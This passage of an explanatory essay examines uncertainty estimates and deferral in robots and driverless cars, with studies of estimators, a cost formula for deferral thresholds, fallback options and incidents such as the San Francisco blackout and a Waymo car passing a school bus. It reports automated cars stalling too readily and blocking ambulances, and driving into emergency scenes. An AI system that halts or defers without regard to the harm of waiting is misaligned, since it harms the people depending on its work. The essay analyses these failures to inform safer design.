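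They used three datasets of human activity. Ego4D has seven activities filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, and their model classified 63.5% of the test recordings correctly. iAssist has motion and gaze sensor data for eight everyday activities, and accuracy was 96.5%. GTEA has 20 activities, and accuracy was about 46%.

To find out when uncertainty becomes useful, they retrained the model on between 5% and 70% of each training set, three times at each size, and calculated the Spearman correlation between each model's uncertainty and its error. They called a model competent once this correlation was reliably above zero in all three repeats and varied little between them. Models became competent at an accuracy of about 33% on GTEA, 58% on Ego4D and 70% on iAssist. Below those levels, the uncertainty scores did not rank errors reliably. The levels are rough because they depend on five training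 sizes, and they differ too much between datasets for an engineer to derive a rule for a new task.

Above those levels, the choice of estimator made little difference. They compared seven estimators on Ego4D: four simple functions of the model's output probabilities, two scores from Monte Carlo dropout, and the entropy of a three-network ensemble. The AUROC for detecting errors ranged from 0.65 to 0.67. When they set the thresholds so that every estimator deferred equally often, each of the other six made the same decision as ordinary entropy in at least 97.8% of cases.

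This may not apply to robot policies that generate movements. In tests by Römer and colleagues, comparing two policies predicted failure much better than measuring the spread of one policy's actions. A classifier that chooses among seven familiar activities is a simpler case, and four of the seven estimators here summarized the same probabilities in different ways.

None of this helps much when the activity is new. Gaus and colleagues removed a random fifth of the activities from training and checked whether entropy could distinguish them from familiar ones in testing. The AUROC was 0.49 on iAssist, 0.42 on GTEA and 0.35 on Ego4D, all no better than chance. On Ego4D, the model was more confident on the unseen activities, with an average top probability of 73.8%, against 66.3% for familiar ones. It probably matched each new activity to the most similar one in its training data. When they removed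 the rarest activities instead, the AUROC on Ego4D rose to 0.67.

They also tested damaged recordings of familiar activities. With half the frames missing on Ego4D, they report that deferring uncertain cases cut the error rate from 38.8% to 11.5%. This is hard to reconcile with their result for undamaged recordings, where even the most confident tenth of the answers were wrong 19.9% of the time. On GTEA, deferring under the same conditions did not reduce errors.

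One simulation connected errors with physical consequences by having a robot go left, straight or right through a narrow passage. As the robot acted on more of its answers instead of deferring, its collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352. Four of the uncertainty estimators had nearly identical collision rates at the same level of autonomy.

This is weak evidence about real danger, because the link between activities and manoeuvres was arbitrary. The researchers numbered the seven activities from 0 to 6, divided each number by three and used the remainder to choose the manoeuvre. Activities 0, 3 and 6 all meant "left", so mistaking one for another did no harm. Wrong manoeuvres could cause collisions, while the usual fallback was to wait safely for a fixed penalty, so more autonomy was almost certain to lead to more collisions. Gaus and colleagues present the simulation as a controlled test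 of decisions rather than an estimate of real risk.

### What an error has to cost

Their formula for choosing a threshold is more widely useful. The expected cost per decision is

J = C_err × risk × coverage + C_def × (1 − coverage)

Coverage is the share of answers the robot acts on, and risk is the error rate among those answers. C_err is the cost of an error, and C_def is the cost of deferring. The formula applies the one-step rule for acting under risk to a sequence of decisions.

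On Ego4D, a robot that always acts is wrong 36.5% of the time, so its cost is 0.365 × C_err. If it acts only on the most confident tenth, it is wrong in 19.9% of those cases and defers the other 90%. Its cost is then

0.1 × 0.199 × C_err + 0.9 × C_def = 0.0199 × C_err + 0.9 × C_def

The second cost is lower only if C_err is more than about 2.6 times C_def (0.9/0.3451). If an error is twice as bad as a deferral, the robot does better by acting every time.

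Always deferring, which incurs a loss of C_def per decision, also becomes better than acting on the most confident tenth once an error is more than 1/0.199, or about 5, times as bad as a deferral. The table gives the loss per decision for each policy, with one deferral counted as 1.

| Cost of an error | Always act | Act on the most confident tenth | Always defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1 |
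| 4 | 1.46 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 100 | 36.5 | 2.89 | 1 |

Acting on the most confident tenth is therefore the best of these three options only when an error is between about 2.6 and 5 times as bad as a deferral. A looser threshold might be worthwhile when errors are less serious, and a stricter one when they are more serious, if it could isolate answers that are almost always right.

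The formula assumes that deferring has a fixed cost, which is false if the fallback can cause an accident. When Gaus and colleagues made the simulated robot drive straight ahead instead of waiting, both costs and collisions rose substantially.

It also gives every error the same penalty. For the laundry robot, the average penalty for a failure is about 101, because of the one crushed hand. If the penalty for a deferral is 1, an engineer who used that average in the formula would make the robot defer whenever its chance of failure exceeded about 1%, and it would fold very little laundry. If a separate sensor could reliably detect hands and stop the arm, the remaining failures would be dropped cloths, with a penalty no higher than that for a deferral, and the robot could attempt every fold.

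## What the robot does when it is unsure

A warning helps only if the robot can do something safer than its normal action. The fourth premise of the argument for caution assumes that it can, which is false whenever the fallback is as likely to cause harm as carrying on. Engineers mostly choose among five fallbacks: stopping, slowing down, retreating to a familiar state, switching to a simpler controller, and asking a person. Each is dangerous in some situations, and the robot has to use it when it is already unsure about its surroundings.

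### Stopping and slowing down

Stopping is a suitable fallback for a robot that stays put without power. An industrial arm bolted to the floor can cut power to its motors, lock its brakes and hold its position, but a humanoid robot that does the same falls over. If the humanoid weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases as much energy as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from almost five metres, so stopping this way would be dangerous near a toddler.

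Emergency stops on ordinary industrial robots usually end by removing power, so they do not work well for robots that have to balance. A balancing robot can instead crouch or sit down under power, but this takes time and a clear patch of floor, and it depends on the same joints and sensors that may have caused the uncertainty. ISO, the international standards body, has been working on a separate safety standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, which was still a working draft in 2025.

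Slowing down makes a crash gentler, which is why Kahn and colleagues built it into their drone and model car, but it helps much less with a hazard that is dangerous at any speed. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected a flooded stretch of road that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, said the fault could lead to loss of control, and a recall followed. Better detection would not have helped, because the car noticed the danger in time but responded in the wrong way.

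### Retreating and switching controllers

A driverless car's usual fallback is to pull over to the side of the road. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Being parked at the kerb is a safe and familiar state for a car, but this one could not get there safely, and it would have been better to stay where it was, in a live traffic lane.

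A learned filter can also send a robot in the wrong direction. Without a special exception, the filter that Seo and colleagues built would have steered a simulated car away from a safe escape route just because the route was unfamiliar.

Switching to a simpler controller works when that controller doesn't depend on whatever has failed. Wang and colleagues gave their four-legged robot a backup that walks by feel. This is sensible on rough ground in fog but dangerous at the top of a staircase, because the robot detects the drop only when its foot reaches it.

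The fallback may also be unreliable in unfamiliar states, which is probably why the simulated cart in the experiments by Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues failed while its safety policy was in control. Because the fallback is designed to take over in such states, an engineer needs evidence of how it performs there, and tests under ordinary conditions are a poor substitute.

### Asking a person

A robot that asks a person for help can still make a mistake if the person answers wrongly. Asking looks safer than the other fallbacks, since the robot can wait for the answer and the person may understand the scene better. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case from 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle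 to stop for a school bus that was loading children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. But the car had first reacted correctly, and it broke the law only because it asked for help. Theoretical work on asking for help usually assumes that the mentor gives safe advice.

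Driverless car companies rely on such advice more than many passengers realise. For the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff questioned seven companies about their remote assistants. Every company assured them that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. That may work when an assistant suggests driving into a wall the car can see. The assurance is much less convincing when a car asks for help because it can't tell whether a bus's lights are flashing, since it then has little basis for overruling the answer.

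A company could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000. But two people looking at the same blurred image will often make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller. The number of questions to answer would also double.

Several of the companies said they often design their cars to pull over if no answer comes in time. The senator's staff object that this assumes the car can pull over without help.

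### Acting, asking or learning

A robot can also ask for the wrong kind of help. If it doesn't know which bin its owner wants a cup in, the owner can tell it in one sentence, but if it knows the bin and can't grip the cup, somebody has to show it how. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system for robot arms that tries to tell these cases apart.

The arm's policy first draws ten possible movements. A world model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The system merges descriptions that mean the same thing, adds the option "none of the above", and has a vision-language model estimate how likely each option is to be what the person wants. Conformal prediction then supplies a cutoff, and the system keeps every option above it. The robot's next step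 depends on which options are left:

- If one movement is left, the robot carries it out.
- If several options are left, it asks the person what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to take over the controls, and later learns from the correction.

The cutoff came from 80 example runs, half of them with ambiguous instructions. Each run's score was 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave any correct option during the run. For a target of 85%, the conformal rule sets the cutoff at the 69th smallest of the 80 scores. If that score were 0.9, the system would keep every option with a probability of at least 10%.

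Vision-language models tend to be overconfident in this role, especially when every movement on offer does the same thing. Yuan and colleagues therefore had the model first list what the person might mean, then combine its answers:

P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) × P(meaning | instruction)

Suppose someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten of the robot's candidate movements put it in the right-hand hole. A model that rates the options directly will nearly always choose the right-hand hole. If the model instead first considers a 15% chance that the person is left-handed, it gives about 15% to "none of the above", which is above a 10% cutoff, so the robot asks for help.

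This method reached the 85% target in simulation and on two real tasks, and it best balanced covering the right options with avoiding needless questions. When the model reasoned step by step instead, it often treated everything as ambiguous, so it asked questions in nearly 100% of cases.

In a task of putting a cup in a bin, an earlier system that picked movements without calibration raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when the instructions were clear, but by only 15 when they were ambiguous. Asking questions added another 15 points in the ambiguous cases, and learning from the person's corrections added 15 more. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so a 15-point gain is only three extra successes. It is plausible that these methods help, but the sizes of the gains are rough estimates.

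The researchers also measured the share of each run in which a person had to step in. They compared their system with one in which the person watches and decides when to intervene, and another that calls for help when the policies in an ensemble disagree.

| Task | Act, ask or learn | Person decides | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block into a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
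| Simulated nut on a peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

The ensemble requested the most help on all three tasks. Yuan and colleagues argue that an ensemble's policies can propose different movements even when all of them would work, for example when there are several good ways to grasp a cup. The comparison somewhat favours their system, because they counted answering a question as one time step of human effort, and reading and answering it may well take longer.

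Their forerunner was KnowNo (2023), in which a language model proposes plans in words and the robot asks a person to choose when conformal prediction leaves more than one. KnowNo depended on the robot being able to carry out whichever plan the person chose. The newer system doesn't, but it does depend on the descriptions matching what the movements will do. It would fail if the world model wrongly predicted a successful grasp. An 85% guarantee also allows a wrong decision in about one run in seven, which is tolerable for cups. When the robot asks for help, it leaves the cup in place until the person answers.

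### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. Waymo had introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post the company published three days after the blackout.

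Waymo (2026) set out the timeline in a filing with California's utilities regulator. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them at first. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started returning some cars to its depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed down. Some cars sat waiting at dark junctions in streets that were already jammed. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park cars or return them to its depots. Its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals by the time of the suspension, or at least by the end of the day.

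Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for congestion and other ordinary causes, so the number of cars stuck waiting for a reply is unknown.

The harm fell on people outside the cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews on two callouts, one of them to the burning substation. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. At a March 2026 hearing, the head of the emergency department testified that her staff had called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold,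 The Voice of San Francisco reported.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate because the software made the cars wait for a reply, and whether that was safe depended on how many people were answering. Waiting is reasonable if replies take seconds, but not if they may take many minutes.

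### When every car asks at once

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. That could be plenty on an ordinary day. If each car requests help once an hour, at random, and each request takes a minute to answer, an average of 50 assistants will be busy. Because the cars' requests are independent, they will be spread out, and more than 70 assistants will be needed at once well under 1% of the time.

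Suppose a blackout makes 300 of the cars request help within the same minute. Only about 20 assistants are free, so the last car waits 15 minutes, or longer if any of the 300 reaches a second dark signal in the meantime. To answer every car within a minute, the company would need about 350 assistants, most of whom would be idle on any other day.

This problem gets worse as the fleet grows, because random variation in demand shrinks relative to the average, and a company can keep proportionally fewer assistants in reserve for an event that affects many cars at once. With ten times as many cars, an average of 500 assistants are busy in ordinary conditions, and the number seldom rises above 570. A company trying to limit wages might therefore employ 570 people instead of 700. If a blackout then hits a tenth of the fleet, 70 free assistants face 3,000 questions, and the last car waits 43 minutes.

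Statistical guarantees can hide the problem of many cars asking questions at once. A threshold might be calibrated so that cars ask unnecessary questions only 1% of the time. That guarantee holds whether each car asks at scattered moments through the year or the whole fleet asks together for three and a half days and never otherwise.

Judging by Waymo's published numbers, a shortage of people may not fully explain the backlog. One-minute answers for all 7,000 crossings would have taken 117 hours. Seventy assistants working from noon to 11 p.m. provide 770 hours. They also had the rest of the fleet to look after, and some cars may have needed several answers, but 770 hours is more than six times 117. The questions must have come in a sharp peak, taken far longer than a minute, or waited in a badly run queue.

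In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suspected that the queue of requests contributed to the delays. He has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and warns that they can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another. The order of the answers matters in such cases, because telling the second car to go achieves nothing until the first one has moved. A system that treats each car as independent cannot work out that order.

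The blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blames the delays on the volume of requests, but an earthquake could cut the cars off from their assistants altogether, in which case hiring more would not help.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request remote assistance. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars that meet dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo manager told city officials at the March hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company's blog post had described the aim as letting the cars navigate dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

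This is a sensible fix, because a blackout raises thousands of questions that have much the same answer, and one person can confirm the outage for every car. But a wrong message about a region would mislead every car in it, while the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus misled only one. Even after the outage is confirmed, each car still has to judge whether the driver coming from the left will stop.

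The rule for weighing a pause against a disaster treats the harm of pausing as fixed, but the episode shows that this harm can depend on how many cars pause. One car that pauses for a minute at a dark junction does almost no harm, while the hundredth to pause in the same few streets may trap an ambulance. A threshold that engineers chose for one car on a quiet evening would be wrong for hundreds of cars in a blackout, even if every car estimated its own chance of a collision perfectly. A car deciding by itself can't correct for this, because it has no information about how many others are waiting.

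### Blocking emergency crews and driving into their scenes

On 8 July 2026, the US regulator NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Some cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had driven into active emergency scenes, or had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this unacceptable and demanded meetings with the developers by the end of the month.

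The letter also argues that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". A burning building may be unfamiliar to a controller trained on few examples, but fires are common in a large city. Unfamiliarity depends on what data the engineers collected, so a company that runs thousands of cars can't treat it as bad luck.

A car that blocks an ambulance is stopping too readily, while one that drives into a fire scene is not stopping readily enough. Changing the uncertainty threshold makes one error less likely but the other more likely, whereas better detection or a better fallback can reduce both.

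On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi made both errors within a few seconds. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how the car came upon heavy smoke hiding a fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. The car drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away, but by the time it stopped it was inside the fire scene. It reversed with guidance from a remote operator, and the crew then put out cones. Zoox recalled the software on 105 vehicles because it might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. The company found no similar events and no injuries.

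The facts are less clear in a Waymo case from Phoenix on 20 November 2026. *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* (Christiansen, 2026) describes footage of a car crossing police tape into a blocked junction before remote support guided it out. *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) gives two versions. In the first, the car drove through the tape at the scene of a serious crash and got stuck. In Waymo's version, the car had already stopped when an officer tied tape between a pole and a patrol car. The tape came loose and fell, and the car inched forward, then stopped again when the officer signalled. If Waymo's version is right, the car treated the road as open once the tape was down.

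By then Waymo had stopped offering driverless rides on freeways. On 5 November, three of its cars had entered an active construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

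An earlier recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, partly explains why cars entered construction zones. It cites a failure to recognise the zones and also "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A car could have been avoiding one danger when it drove into an area where people were working.

There is no public evidence that Waymo's decision to make its cars more decisive at dark signals contributed to any of these later cases.

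### What the incidents leave unknown

None of these companies publishes its cars' uncertainty scores, so nobody outside Zoox can check whether the car's uncertainty rose as it approached the smoke. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether the detector missed the danger or the threshold was too high. The closest thing to a published score is a phrase in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which followed a collision in Las Vegas. When another vehicle crept out of a driveway and then stopped, a Zoox car travelling at more than 40 miles per hour could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would keep pulling out, and plan its path around that movement. Zoox is describing miscalibration in a deployed vehicle, but the phrase doesn't show how often it occurs.

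These cars are also imperfect examples of learned controllers because they combine trained networks with detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and rules that engineers wrote, such as the one about dark signals. The blackout is good evidence about what happens when hundreds of machines wait for permission at once, since that problem doesn't depend on how each machine determined that it was unsure, but it is much weaker evidence about uncertainty estimates in neural networks.

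A list of incidents also gives no rate unless we know how many times one could have happened. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's staff how often their cars ask for help, so the wrong answer about the school bus might have been one in a thousand answers or one in ten million. Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. Many people were stuck in San Francisco's gridlock that evening, and some may have held up ambulances, but no one seems to have counted.

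*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the software keeps changing, which means many of those miles were driven by older versions.

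The comparison makes it hard to argue that cautious defaults have made these cars dangerous overall. But it doesn't isolate the moments when a car was unsure, and it counts only crashes. An ambulance delayed 40 minutes behind a stationary car doesn't appear in the figures, even if the delay harms the patient. The 270 million miles are a very large sample of ordinary driving but include few blackouts on the scale of San Francisco's, so they offer little evidence about how the fleet will behave in the next one.
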